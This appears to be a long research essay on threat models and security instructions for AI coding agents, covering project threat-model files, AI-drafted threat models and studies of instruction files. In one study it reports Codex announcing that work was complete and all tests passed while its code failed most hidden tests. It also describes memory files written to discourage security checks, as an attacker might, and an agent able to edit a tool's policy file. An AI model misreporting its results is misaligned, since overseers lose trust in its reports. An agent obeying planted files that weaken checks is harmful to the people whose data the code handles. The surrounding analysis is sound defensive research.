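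Django's policy also has a "Note for AI Tools". It requires a tool to disclose its involvement, describe a reproducible problem and point out anything that might break the rules. Its last instruction is to finish the report with the meaning of life according to Monty Python and a position on whether P = NP, presumably to catch people who submit a tool's output without reading it.

### Formats and file names

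Apache Groovy, a programming language that runs on the Java virtual machine, has a threat model in prose and a companion YAML file for scanning tools. The YAML file assigns each role a level of trust. For example, developers are trusted, but an application's end users are not. The file also contains a closed list of attacker abilities, and findings that require any other ability are out of scope. Some entries, such as assumptions about the environment, have a tag that distinguishes documented facts and maintainers' decisions from inferences.

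Some entries would be directly useful to an agent writing code. A Groovy programmer can put a value into a database query with a placeholder inside the string, or by joining pieces of text with a plus sign. The two look much alike, but Groovy's database library sends the placeholder's value as data, while the joined text has the same flaw as the query in `export_report`. The file records this difference and lists "false friends", features that resemble security boundaries but are not.

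The file gives scanners rules for dismissing findings, each with an exception. A tool should dismiss a finding that only gives an attacker another way to do something they could already do (G is a subset of B), unless it crosses a trust boundary the attacker had not already crossed. The tool must pass ambiguous cases to a human as a "MODEL-GAP". This partly answers the worry that a closed list of attackers leaves out attacks nobody foresaw, but only if the tool recognises the ambiguity.

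YAML helps conventional programs, which need fixed fields. A language model can also read prose, and the scanners that read curl's policy needed no special format. Keeping a threat model in both YAML and prose creates a risk that the two versions will diverge. Groovy's maintainers have made the prose version authoritative.

Security Insights is the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) standard format for facts about a project's security. For a couple of years, it has had fields for what is in and out of scope for vulnerability reports, but the developer who scanned curl had not seen a scanner that uses them.

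That developer also collected about 500 repositories with some kind of threat model file. The files had names such as `THREAT-MODEL.md`, `threat_model.md` and `ThreatModel.md`, and some were three folders deep. Node.js puts its threat model in `SECURITY.md`, and curl lists its exclusions in a disclosure policy. OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) requires threat modeling only at its highest level, for projects with many regular users, and the requirement doesn't specify a file name.

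An agent that searches for "threat model" may miss a file called "disclosure policy". The simplest remedy is to link to the document from the agent instruction file, which the agent loads for every task. When Tarreau worried that nobody would read a separate file, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that "AI tools are good at following links". Tarreau asked him not to forget the minority of reporters who are still human.

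### Does publishing the assumptions help attackers?

Attackers can learn from a threat model which attacks the defenders are not guarding against. The kernel's document, for example, reveals that its developers won't treat a bug in reading maliciously crafted disks as an emergency. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' interviews wanted to keep a project's threat model confidential, and a company could reasonably want the same for a document revealing that its internal services trust one another.

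Secrecy protects open-source software less than it seems to. Attackers can read the code, and they did not need the kernel's document to think of attacking phones through USB. AI tools have reduced that protection further. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November update that sends fixes for bugs found with AI through the public process. Several researchers often find such a bug on the same day, so according to the kernel's guide, "Keeping it private would protect nobody". The OpenJS Foundation calls similar findings in Node.js "effectively public already".

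But these arguments are about individual bugs in public code, so they don't apply to a private service whose code attackers can't read. Even for the kernel, reporters send the program that triggers an AI-found bug privately to the maintainers, and leave the exploit details out of the public description of the fix.

A company can keep the threat model it writes for a coding agent in its private repository, where anyone who can read it can also read the code. The document should still leave out passwords and unfixed vulnerabilities, which an agent rarely needs to write a new function. Anyone who can edit the file can also influence the agent, so changes to it should get the same review as code changes.

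### A threat model for the export service

The example below is for setting (c), where `export_report` serves the public and the customers are business rivals. The session is the server's record of who has logged in. The file and field names are invented.

```text
THREAT MODEL: public report service

Customers use this service to export their own orders.
Many of our customers compete with each other.

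We protect each customer's orders and the fact that they are a customer. We also protect server files outside `templates/` and the availability of the service.

A threat model should say who the attackers are, what they can do, and what they cannot do. For example, it might say that anyone on the internet could attack, but that the most likely attacker is a logged-in user who wants a rival's orders. It would add that attackers choose every value in a request, including `template` and `customer_id`, and can send many requests, but cannot change `session.customer_id`, which the login system sets.

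WE TRUST
- session.customer_id, the server and its administrators.
- Nothing else. Treat any other input as hostile.

A threat model written for an AI reader should include specific rules for new code, such as the following examples for an application that handles customer orders. Before reading orders, code should check that `customer_id` equals `session.customer_id`, because the gateway checks only that the caller has logged in. It should return the same reply for "no such customer" and "not your customer". It should open a template only if the template's full path is inside `templates/`, and pass values to the database as parameters, never as query text. It should also enforce the account's export limit and log who exported what.

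We do not defend against customers who leak their own orders, because they can already see those orders. Download links must still require a login. We also do not defend against malicious server administrators, because they can read the database. Support staff cannot read it, and they use a separate service.

DO NOT COPY
- reports/old_export.py. It dates from when only staff could reach
  this service, and it has no ownership check.

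If a task depends on an assumption missing from this file, ask.
```

Most of these lines contain something an agent could not reliably infer from the request or from `export_report`. Rules 3 and 4 are standard practice, and a general security reminder could cover them, but rule 1 depends on knowing both that the customers are rivals and where the login system keeps the caller's identity. To follow rule 1, the agent also has to give the function access to the session.

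## Can an AI system draft the threat model and ask about what it cannot know?

Somebody has to write a file like the one for the export service, and several of the developers Kaur and colleagues interviewed thought structured threat modeling would take time they did not have. An AI system can do most of the reading and drafting. It cannot learn from the code that two customers are rivals, so it also needs a way to mark its guesses and ask a person questions.

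### From a repository to a draft

OpenAI publishes a threat-modeling skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads when a user asks for a threat model. In Tessl's copy, *security-threat-model*, the agent first lists the program's components, data stores and the entry points where outside data or requests come in. It separates the code that runs in production from tests and build tools. It must not claim that a component or safeguard exists without evidence from the repository.

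Next, the agent describes each trust boundary as a connection between two particular components and notes its authentication, input validation and rate limits. It works out what attackers could and could not realistically do, given the program's exposure and intended use, so that it doesn't exaggerate the danger. It then writes a few threats as paths an attacker could follow, ranks them by likelihood and impact, and identifies the assumptions that most affect the ranking.

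At this point the agent must summarise those assumptions, ask the user to confirm or correct them, and ask one to three questions about missing context, such as whether the service is exposed to the internet or whether several customers share it. It must wait for the answers before writing the final report. If the user can't or won't answer, the agent must list the remaining assumptions and make any recommendations that depend on them conditional.

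*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services that divides similar work among several agents. One scans the repository, another interviews the user, and a third writes each threat as a sentence of the form "an actor with this access can take this action, with this result", which forces it to name an attacker. Ordinary software then checks that each threat refers to a component found in the scan. People can make corrections after the scan, during the interview and once the threats are ready. Correcting the scan is especially useful because every later stage builds on it.

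### Codex Security

Codex Security is OpenAI's agent for finding and patching vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, it prompts a model to summarise the repository's architecture and entry points, classify the type of repository and run specialised extractors. It merges the results into a project overview that serves as the threat model. The agent uses this overview to find and rank vulnerabilities. OpenAI also intends the proposed patches to fit the system's purpose.

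The team can edit the overview, and OpenAI recommends editing it first when the findings seem off. Its four-sentence example of a useful threat model describes a public interface for account changes that accepts file uploads and relies on an internal service to check identities, and ends with the areas to review first. A model could infer from the word "public" that strangers might attack, but the example omits what one customer is allowed to learn about another.

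Codex Security drafts the threat model, and the team then corrects it. Some users paste the draft into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, talk it through and paste the improved version back. The system can also refine the threat model when a user changes the severity of a finding. This kind of refinement works best for mistakes that produce a visibly wrong finding. If the draft wrongly treats some input as trustworthy, the scan may report nothing there, so the team sees no finding that would reveal the mistake.

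OpenAI reported when it released a research preview that false positives had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories during the beta, and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%. In one case, repeated scans of the same repositories produced 84% less noise than at the start. But the product changed in other ways during the beta, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without the threat model, so it is unknown how much the threat model contributed to the improvement. The figures also don't cover vulnerabilities the scans missed.

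The later threat-model skill in OpenAI's codex-security repository gives more weight to what people have already written. The agent must leave a user's own threat model unchanged unless the user asks for a revision. If an input the user explicitly required is missing, the agent must ask for it rather than substitute a generated threat model. It reuses a stored draft only if the draft matches the current version of the code. This partly addresses the complaint that written threat models go out of date, although a company can change who its customers are without changing any code.

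### Marking what a person has confirmed

A draft mixes facts from the documentation with guesses, and a later reader needs to tell them apart. Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work on open-source software, has written a rubric for threat models that many Apache projects now follow. One of them is Apache Magpie (2026), a collection of AI skills and tools that help maintainers handle security reports, code review and releases. Its threat model uses four tags:

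| Tag | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|
| documented | A file that the maintainers wrote contains it |
| maintainer | A member of the project's management committee confirmed it on the record |
| assumption | It is a cautious default that nobody has confirmed |
| inferred | It comes from reading the code, or from the absence of a feature, and the project has no default |

Each assumption or inferred claim also carries the number of an open question. An inferred claim never justifies closing a bug report. Under the "strict" policy that Magpie's maintainers chose, an assumption doesn't justify it either, and a report that depends on one goes to a person. A coding agent could follow a similar rule and never leave out a check just because it guesses that callers are trustworthy.

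By November 2026, Magpie's maintainers had answered eleven questions, checking each answer against the code, and no assumptions or inferred claims were left. One answer was that tools running outside the agent's sandbox should not trust files that the agent can write inside it. Another question was whether to defend against a change that somebody adds to the main branch without a second person's approval. The maintainers kept that attack in the threat model because they have temporarily stopped requiring such approval. The code alone could not show whether they meant to accept the risk.

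The project also tested its draft by sorting about 40 of its past issues, code changes and scanner alerts blind, using only the threat model. The sorting rules have a fixed order, with exclusions before promises, and sorting stops at the first rule that matches. An exclusion that is too broad can therefore close a report about a broken promise before anyone checks the promise.

The draft had three such exclusions. One excluded the tools for developing Magpie as unsupported, although the project had fixed a bug in which one of them followed links to files outside its sandbox. Another excluded rules that block certain shell commands, but its wording was so broad that it also covered rules on file editing, which the surrounding software does enforce. The third excluded the limits on who may call a certain tool, along with the tool's policy file, which an agent had been able to edit. The maintainers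 narrowed all three claims, then narrowed two more after a later review. The test also exposed gaps, which the project filled with five new promises, such as one that a malformed comment will not crash its statistics tools.

After these changes, no report of a problem that the project had fixed would be closed. This is limited evidence, because the maintainers used the same items to find the threat model's errors and to confirm the repairs. Most of the items were real problems, so the test could show that a threat model excludes too much but not that it excludes too little. Any project with a record of old bugs can still run this check with little effort. A team could check a coding agent's instructions the same way, by asking for each old bug whether the instructions would have required the missing safeguard.

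### What the maintainers corrected

Apache APISIX is a gateway, a server that receives requests and passes them to the services behind it. Its threat model includes the answers to questions raised in the draft. The draft, dated 15 May 2026, had 28 open questions, and the document credits one maintainer, Ming Wen, with answering them that day. The current version has about 70 documented claims, 28 confirmed by a maintainer and none that are only inferred.

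Some answers corrected wrong guesses in the draft. The draft treated some plugins as active by default, but an operator has to switch each one on. It also listed a compromised logging service among the attackers. The maintainers removed that entry because they trust the logging services an operator chooses, but they added a promise that a malicious reply from one cannot crash or hang the gateway.

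Other answers were decisions that only the maintainers could make. APISIX comes with an administrator key that anyone can look up, and a comment in the configuration file warns operators to change it. An AI system can read both, but it cannot decide for the maintainers whether an unchanged key counts as a vulnerability. They decided that it is the operator's mistake. For timing attacks, in which someone deduces a secret from how long a comparison takes, they excluded the encryption layer but required APISIX's own comparisons of keys and passwords to take constant time. The draft did not include this requirement, which now applies to any person or AI system that writes login code for APISIX.

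Several answers just approved a list, such as the seven misuse patterns the draft had proposed. A person who approves long lists in one day may miss an error, and the "maintainer" tag would then give a wrong guess more authority.

### The Apache programme

The Apache Software Foundation's security team sends draft threat models to the maintainers of the foundation's open-source projects. Jarek Potiuk, a member of the team, proposed one for Apache Unomi and said the team's tools had drafted it from the project's public documentation, repository and published vulnerability advisories. The proposal links AGENTS.md to SECURITY.md and SECURITY.md to the threat model, so a coding agent that loads AGENTS.md can find the other two. In a similar proposal to Apache Kudu's maintainers, Potiuk invited them to correct or reject the draft and said it did not need to be finished to be useful.

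According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), 75 project committees with more than 180 repositories signed up to work through a threat model. The security team checked that each threat model was correct and applied to the code before any scan used it. Over three days in August 2026, the foundation scanned 230 repositories with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

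The Apache Software Foundation reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than scans without one. It attributes the savings to the AI model spending less effort rediscovering design decisions that the project had already documented. The lower cost suggests that the scanner used the documents, but doesn't show that they are right, since a threat model that wrongly excluded half of the code would reduce the cost even more. The foundation also reports few false positives and some critical vulnerabilities, but gives no figures for either, and it hasn't published how many of the drafts' claims the maintainers had to correct.

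### How complete are the drafts?

The best measurement of completeness is in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used applications that other people deliberately filled with vulnerabilities for security practice. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat in the draft described it or the condition that makes it exploitable. The researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. These are the results for a practice banking application with 63 known vulnerabilities.

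| Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, diagrams | 35 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA, data flow diagram only | 46 (73%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 (86%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 (83%) |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 (92%) |

The first piece of documentation helped a lot. The second did not add to the total, but the two results combined covered more than either did alone. A team that wants a fuller draft can generate it more than once and combine the results. On the second application, a cloud system with seven known vulnerabilities, ThreMoLIA covered all seven and Microsoft's tool covered four.

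The measure doesn't penalise irrelevant threats, so a very long list would score well. The tools also received diagrams of the system, so they did not have to work out its structure from code. GPT-5 may have seen the applications in training, although Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce that risk. The owner's rules are also easy to guess for a bank, since everyone knows that customers must not see one another's accounts.

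*ThreatForest* does start from code. Leo and colleagues ran it on seven sample applications with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three AI raters graded every result, and a fourth AI system could confirm or lower their grades. The threats, attack trees and proposed defences averaged between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. Human experts could review the grades afterwards, but the published figures don't depend on that review.

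The system also produced exactly 12 threats for every application, from a travel-booking site to a car factory, which suggests the number depends more on the system than on the application. A single prompt to the same model, without the chain of agents, gave individual results that were as good or better, but it covered less. A small project may therefore get a decent first draft from a single prompt.

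The quality of the draft also depends on the model. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers graded security reports in which models had to identify a product's assets, describe its architecture and rate the threats to it. GPT-5 mini met all the criteria, while most of the open models' reports fell short of the minimum. Newer open models may well do better.

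These scores measure lists of threats, not how often a draft is wrong about who the attackers are or whom the owner trusts. Those mistakes matter most to an agent choosing its checks. The corrections to APISIX's draft are better evidence about such mistakes, but they come from one project.

### When should a coding assistant interrupt?

A user who requests a threat model expects questions. An assistant that has only been given a programming task must decide for itself whether to interrupt. Let p be the probability that its best guess about some fact is wrong, L the harm if the guess is wrong and nobody notices, and C the cost to the developer of answering. If the developer knows the answer, then

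$$\text{asking is worthwhile} \iff p \times L > C$$

A question that takes a minute to answer is worth asking to avoid a 10% chance of showing customers their rivals' orders, but usually not to avoid the same chance of choosing the wrong date format.

An assistant has to estimate p and L without knowing the answer. ClarifyGPT (2024) has the model write several programs for the same request. If the programs behave differently, the request may be ambiguous, so the assistant asks about it. *CONTRA* (2026) found that this leads to many unnecessary questions, partly because programs can also behave differently when one of them has a bug. *CONTRA*'s method tries to keep only the questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, and uses each answer to choose the next question or stop. In tests with four coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method had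 the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

Comparing the behaviour of sampled programs could easily miss security questions. Versions of `export_report` with and without the ownership check differ only when a customer enters somebody else's ID, so running them on ordinary inputs would not show the need to ask who may see what. If all the sampled programs lack the check, even an attacker's input would reveal no difference.

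Tests of whether AI assistants ask clarifying questions usually instruct them to ask. *ClarEval* (2026) makes complete programming problems ambiguous by leaving out information, removing a constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one, and it instructs the agent to ask when critical details are missing. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents question a simulated client before they build new software, and must clarify details such as how to start the program and what its inputs and outputs are. Good results on such tests would not show that an assistant asks about attackers without being told to ask questions.

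*SWE-Clar* separately scores how well the agent can answer questions about the requirements after the conversation and whether its software passes acceptance tests. If the hidden information included security requirements, the same design could distinguish specification failures from capability failures. However, the simulated client is unusually helpful, because it has the complete requirements and another AI system checks each reply for accuracy before the agent receives it. A real developer may not know, for example, whether two customers compete.

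*Curiosity by Design* (2025) comes closest to connecting clarifying questions with security. In one example, its assistant asked what should happen if a call to another service failed, and the resulting code handled the error. That question was more about reliability than about an attacker. The paper offers the example only as an anecdote and leaves the question of whether clarification makes code more secure to later research.

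How much of developers' time the questions take is less clear. *Curiosity by Design* says unnecessary questions do little harm because they don't noticeably worsen the final answer, but a larger language model stood in for the user in that part of the evaluation, so the result doesn't account for developers' time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains models to ask better questions about software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on users. Putting the answers in a threat model can also save time on later tasks. If a maintainer answers 28 questions once and the answers go into a file that later agents load, those agents don't need to ask them again.

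### Two questions about `export_report`

Suppose an agent has to revise `export_report`, and the project has no threat model. The repository contains a web route that fills both of the function's arguments from the request, and a login module that sets `session.customer_id`. The gateway's settings are in another repository. The agent could write this draft:

```text
READ FROM THE CODE
- The request supplies template, which reaches a file read, and
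  customer_id, which reaches a database query. No code checks either.
- The login module sets session.customer_id, but export_report does
  not receive it.

INFERRED
- The callers are customers, because sessions have a customer ID. (Q1)
- Callers may export only their own orders. (Q2)

QUESTIONS
Q1. Who can reach this route: only you, your staff, or customers?
Q2. What must callers not learn about other customers?
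```

The agent can fix the database query without waiting for a reply, because passing `customer_id` as data works in every setting. If the answer to Q1 is "only me", the agent can skip Q2. If it is "staff", the answer to Q2 may be that account managers must not see one another's clients, in which case the agent has to find out where the company records who manages which client.

For the public service, a useful answer to Q2 would cover both the customers' orders and the fact that they are customers. If the agent asks "May customers see each other's orders?", it would probably get a plain "no" and not learn whether to keep the customer list secret.

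If nobody is there to answer, for example when the agent works overnight, it can add the ownership check, tag the rule as an assumption and mention it when it submits the code. If the assumption is wrong, support staff will find that they can't export a customer's report, and the owner can relax the check. If the agent wrongly leaves the check out, customers can read their rivals' orders and have little reason to report it.

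## Do general security instructions make generated code safer?

Correcting a threat model and answering an agent's questions takes time, so a developer may prefer to use one general instruction for every task. It can be a reminder in the request ("write secure code"), a persona that tells the model to act as a security expert, or a standing rule in the agent instruction file, so that nobody has to repeat it. These instructions don't normally describe the attackers. They can prompt a model to use defences it already knows, but they don't give it facts about the particular system, such as that two customers are rivals.

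### What developers put in instruction files

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories that AI agents contribute to for *Agent READMEs*. Their content analysis found test procedures in 75.9% of files and architecture in 68.1%, but security in only 14.8%.

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher count, with a section on security or secrets in 36.3% of AGENTS.md files and 29.9% of CLAUDE.md files. More projects may now be writing about security, but the two groups of researchers sampled repositories differently, and the newer category explicitly includes the handling of secrets. Developers rarely remove such sections. In the change histories examined, they added 116 headings about security and deleted 18.

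A file with a security section may still contain little about security. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites an analysis of 12,110 rules files for the Cursor editor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. These figures don't show how many files mention an attacker.

### How an agent loads the file

The file's name determines which agents read it. Anthropic's Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder at the start of each session, and loads a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder when it works in that subfolder. By default it does not load AGENTS.md, which OpenAI's Codex uses, unless CLAUDE.md imports it. If a team writes its security rules only in AGENTS.md, Claude Code may therefore work without them even when Codex follows them.

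Some projects keep a separate file for each agent, and the files can become inconsistent. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections, where each pair covered the same topic in different files from the same repository. In 16.1% of the pairs, the guidance differed enough that an agent might behave differently depending on which file it read.

Once loaded, the file shares the model's input with everything else the agent reads. The median file in Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' collection has between 336 and 535 words, depending on the agent, so it soon makes up a small part of that input. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration, so the model may not follow it.

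*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested which features of a configuration file affect whether a coding agent follows it. The file contained an instruction for Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. The agent never wrote this comment in sessions without the file, so its presence indicated that the agent was following the instruction. Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction within it, split the guidance across several files, and added a second file with a rule against such comments. None of these changes had a detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is stronger for file length and the contradictory rule than for the instruction's position and the split into several files.

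Compliance did decline as the agent wrote more code. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. At a steady rate, that would reduce odds of nine to one on the first function to about four to one by the fifteenth, but the decline was uneven, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. Such a decline would be a serious problem for a security rule, because an agent that adds the ownership check to nine web routes and omits it from the tenth has still exposed every customer's orders. A rule about ownership is also harder to follow than a rule about a comment, since the agent has to find out who owns what.

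Insecure code already in the repository can also weaken a security instruction. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure than when it was secure. A general security hint made agents copy the insecure pattern less often but did not stop them. Telling them to follow the existing code style made them copy it more often. About half of the files in Shanto and colleagues' study have a section on code style. If that section includes an instruction to imitate nearby code, not just formatting rules, it may undermine a security rule in the same file.

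### Do the files help agents complete tasks?

Most research on instruction files measures whether the agent's code passes functional tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, and AI-generated replacements lowered it by 2%. Either difference could be due to chance. Both kinds of file made the agents take more steps, which raised costs by about a fifth.

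The agents did follow the instructions. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Overviews of the repository did not help them find the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting a file to requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover, which would include a rule about rival customers.

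Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three repositories, with 288 scored runs in total. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without the project's context file and 55.6% with it. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri estimates that an experiment this small had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

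Khatri also read the runs that almost succeeded and found that the agents usually lacked skill rather than information. In one, the task was to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The file did help where it contained a fact the agent could not easily guess. One project's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the suite 2.44 times per run with the warning and 3.67 without it.

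Neither study measured security, and a file could prevent many vulnerabilities without changing the success rate, so their results don't settle whether the files improve security. Khatri's explanation may also apply less well to security, because developers often leave security requirements out of a request.

### Reminders and personas

The best evidence for reminders still comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested a single sentence that greatly helped three models but hardly helped a fourth. The generic reminder in *BaxBench* also helped Claude Opus 4.5. Zhao and colleagues tell agents to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities", and keep the wording simple because tuning a prompt for security might make the code work less often.

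There is less evidence that giving a model a security persona makes its code safer. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) gave ten models 84 requests for C or C++ programs, each designed around a type of weakness. Each model answered once as "a helpful assistant" and once after being described as good at online safety and at writing secure code. They then checked the programs with three static analysis tools, which search code for known patterns of weakness without running it.

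CodeQL found fewer types of weakness in the security personas' code than in the ordinary assistants' code (29 versus 37), but Snyk Code found more (12 versus 10). The number of types is a poor measure of how much code is affected. Across the ten models, CodeQL flagged 187 of 836 files from the ordinary assistants and 181 of 810 from the security personas, or 22% in both cases. The persona lowered the rate for four models, left it about the same for four, and raised it for CodeLlama and CodeGemma. All ten models are old (the best known are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), so the result may not hold for current ones.

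*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam et al., 2026) studied 44 professional developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, which ran GPT-4o at the time, and another without AI help. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. With Copilot, 91% of developers got the Gmail task working, compared with 45% without it. The researchers had told participants that their programs would be assessed for security, but none of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

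One participant asked Copilot to act as "a tech architect and security expert" for the connection task. Its first answer contained all three mistakes that the researchers found in that task. One was accepting any certificate, the document a server uses to prove its identity, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. Copilot corrected that mistake when the participant asked it to double-check its work for security.

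This was a single case, so Mousavi and colleagues tried a similar follow-up on the 38 chats still available, asking Copilot to review and improve the code. Copilot fixed an outdated or unspecified encryption standard in 13 of 14 programs. It added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. In the Gmail programs, it neither added nor mentioned three standard protections, including PKCE, which stops a thief from using an intercepted login code. A review request is as general as a persona, but it may work better because the model has code to inspect for mistakes.

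### Security rules in a standing file

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran a DeepSeek model. The agents extended small web applications under three conditions: with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of the same length. The neutral file helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of extra text.

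Automated checkers flagged 31 places in the agents' code. Dhuri read each one without knowing which condition it came from and judged them all to be false alarms. No condition produced real bugs of the relevant kinds, so there were none for the rules to prevent. Each application's main file had at most 123 lines, and tasks this small may be too easy for current agents to make such mistakes.

The file did affect whether the code worked. One rule required idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request so that, for example, it doesn't charge a customer twice. Another required the agent to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify these keys. Three of the agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden functional tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with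 the neutral file, so the rules themselves caused the drop.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests passed because it had written them for the requirement it added. The 11 steps came from only four applications, and Dhuri ran each combination once, so it's unclear how often this would happen. A team can avoid this kind of conflict by stating which instruction takes priority, or by limiting the rule to the tasks that need it.

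Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested memory files that discouraged defensive checks. The files presented this advice as ordinary engineering guidance, as an attacker might. If general advice in a file strongly affects security, these files should have made the code noticeably less secure. Three combinations of agent and model completed 36 C and C++ tasks with no file, with a moderate version and with a forceful one. Compared with no file, the share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons.

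These figures are about what chance would produce. Among 204 comparisons of the same task with and without a file, the security result differed in 30, or about one in seven, and the version without the file was the secure one in exactly half of those. Suppose that a fraction q of n tasks change their result at random, equally often in each direction. The measured difference between the two conditions then has a standard deviation of

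$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1/7}{36}} \approx 0.063$$

or about six percentage points. For a real effect of five points to stand two standard deviations clear of zero, the researchers would have needed about 230 tasks, or several runs of each task. Files that discourage checks may therefore do some harm that this experiment was too small to detect. The same problem affects most small tests of security instructions.

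Projects can also adopt rules written by others. OpenSSF publishes a guide to security instructions for coding assistants, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has a rule set called Project CodeGuard. The experiments above included neither. Dhuri's results suggest that a team adopting a long list of rules should check that its agent still passes the project's functional tests, because more rules give the agent more chances to find a conflict with the task.

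### Why do the results conflict?

Part of the answer is in the scoring. Let F be the probability that the code works and S the probability that working code is secure. Then

$$P(\text{works and is secure}) = F \times S$$

If a study counts only weaknesses and doesn't test whether the code works, a model can improve its score by writing less. This happened with Llama 2 in Shahid and colleagues' experiment. The security persona cut the share of its files that CodeQL flagged from 10% to 5%, but the model also wrote code for only 62 of the 84 requests, down from 83. Scoring security and function together creates a different problem, because a harmless extra requirement counts the same as a broken program. Such a score would have counted Codex's unrequested keys as failures even where they made the code safer.

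Wu and colleagues report both rates, so S can be calculated. Each table cell shows the result without the reminder, then with it.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 28% → 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 24% → 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 25% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 24% → 27% |

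Without the reminder, about a quarter of each model's working code was secure, so the four seemed equally careful. With it, three of them showed they could do much better, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably could not. Wu and colleagues' experts found gaps in basic defences in its failed attempts, including validation "in name only". Telling such a model to be careful mostly reveals that it lacks the ability to write secure code. Lack of ability may also explain why the personas did so little for the much weaker models that Shahid and colleagues tested.

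The results also depended on the type of weakness. With the reminder, the three responsive models produced functional and secure code in about half of the tasks on path handling, memory safety and deserialization (turning incoming data into objects). These weaknesses have standard defences that a model can apply when reminded about security. The success rate remained among the lowest for information exposure, which has no such defence.

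For `export_report`, a reminder might lead a strong model to add the ownership check, since many web applications need one. But the reminder gives the model no reason to send the same reply for "no such customer" and "not your customer".

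## Does naming the risks and requirements of the particular task work better?

A general reminder leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. A more specific prompt names the weaknesses that code for the task is likely to have, or the requirements it must meet. *BaxBench*'s oracle prompt does this using knowledge of the tests, which no developer has. Several systems try to produce equally specific guidance from the developer's request alone.

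### Analysing the risks before coding

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a system that uses two models. The first, the selector, reads the request and lists the CWE identifiers of a few weaknesses that could plausibly arise in the code. Ordinary software discards any identifier that isn't in the official CWE list and looks up the description and recommended defences for the rest. It adds these to the request, with an instruction to apply the defences and keep the required behaviour. The second model then writes the code. BRACE doesn't train either model or supply example programs.

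The largest gains came on CyberNative, a public set of requests that invite vulnerable code. Four small open models wrote safe programs in 33.9% of cases on average with a general request for secure code, and in 91.2% with BRACE. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 21.8% with no mention of security, 84.3% with the general request and 95.4% with BRACE.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for everyday work. Some CyberNative requests ask for unsafe code outright, such as copying a long string into a short buffer with `strcpy`. A model that follows such a request fails, so part of the gain may come from giving the model a reason to depart from its instructions. In addition, a small AI classifier did the grading, and it agreed with human labels on only 84% of 142 generated Python programs.

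### Looking up past vulnerabilities

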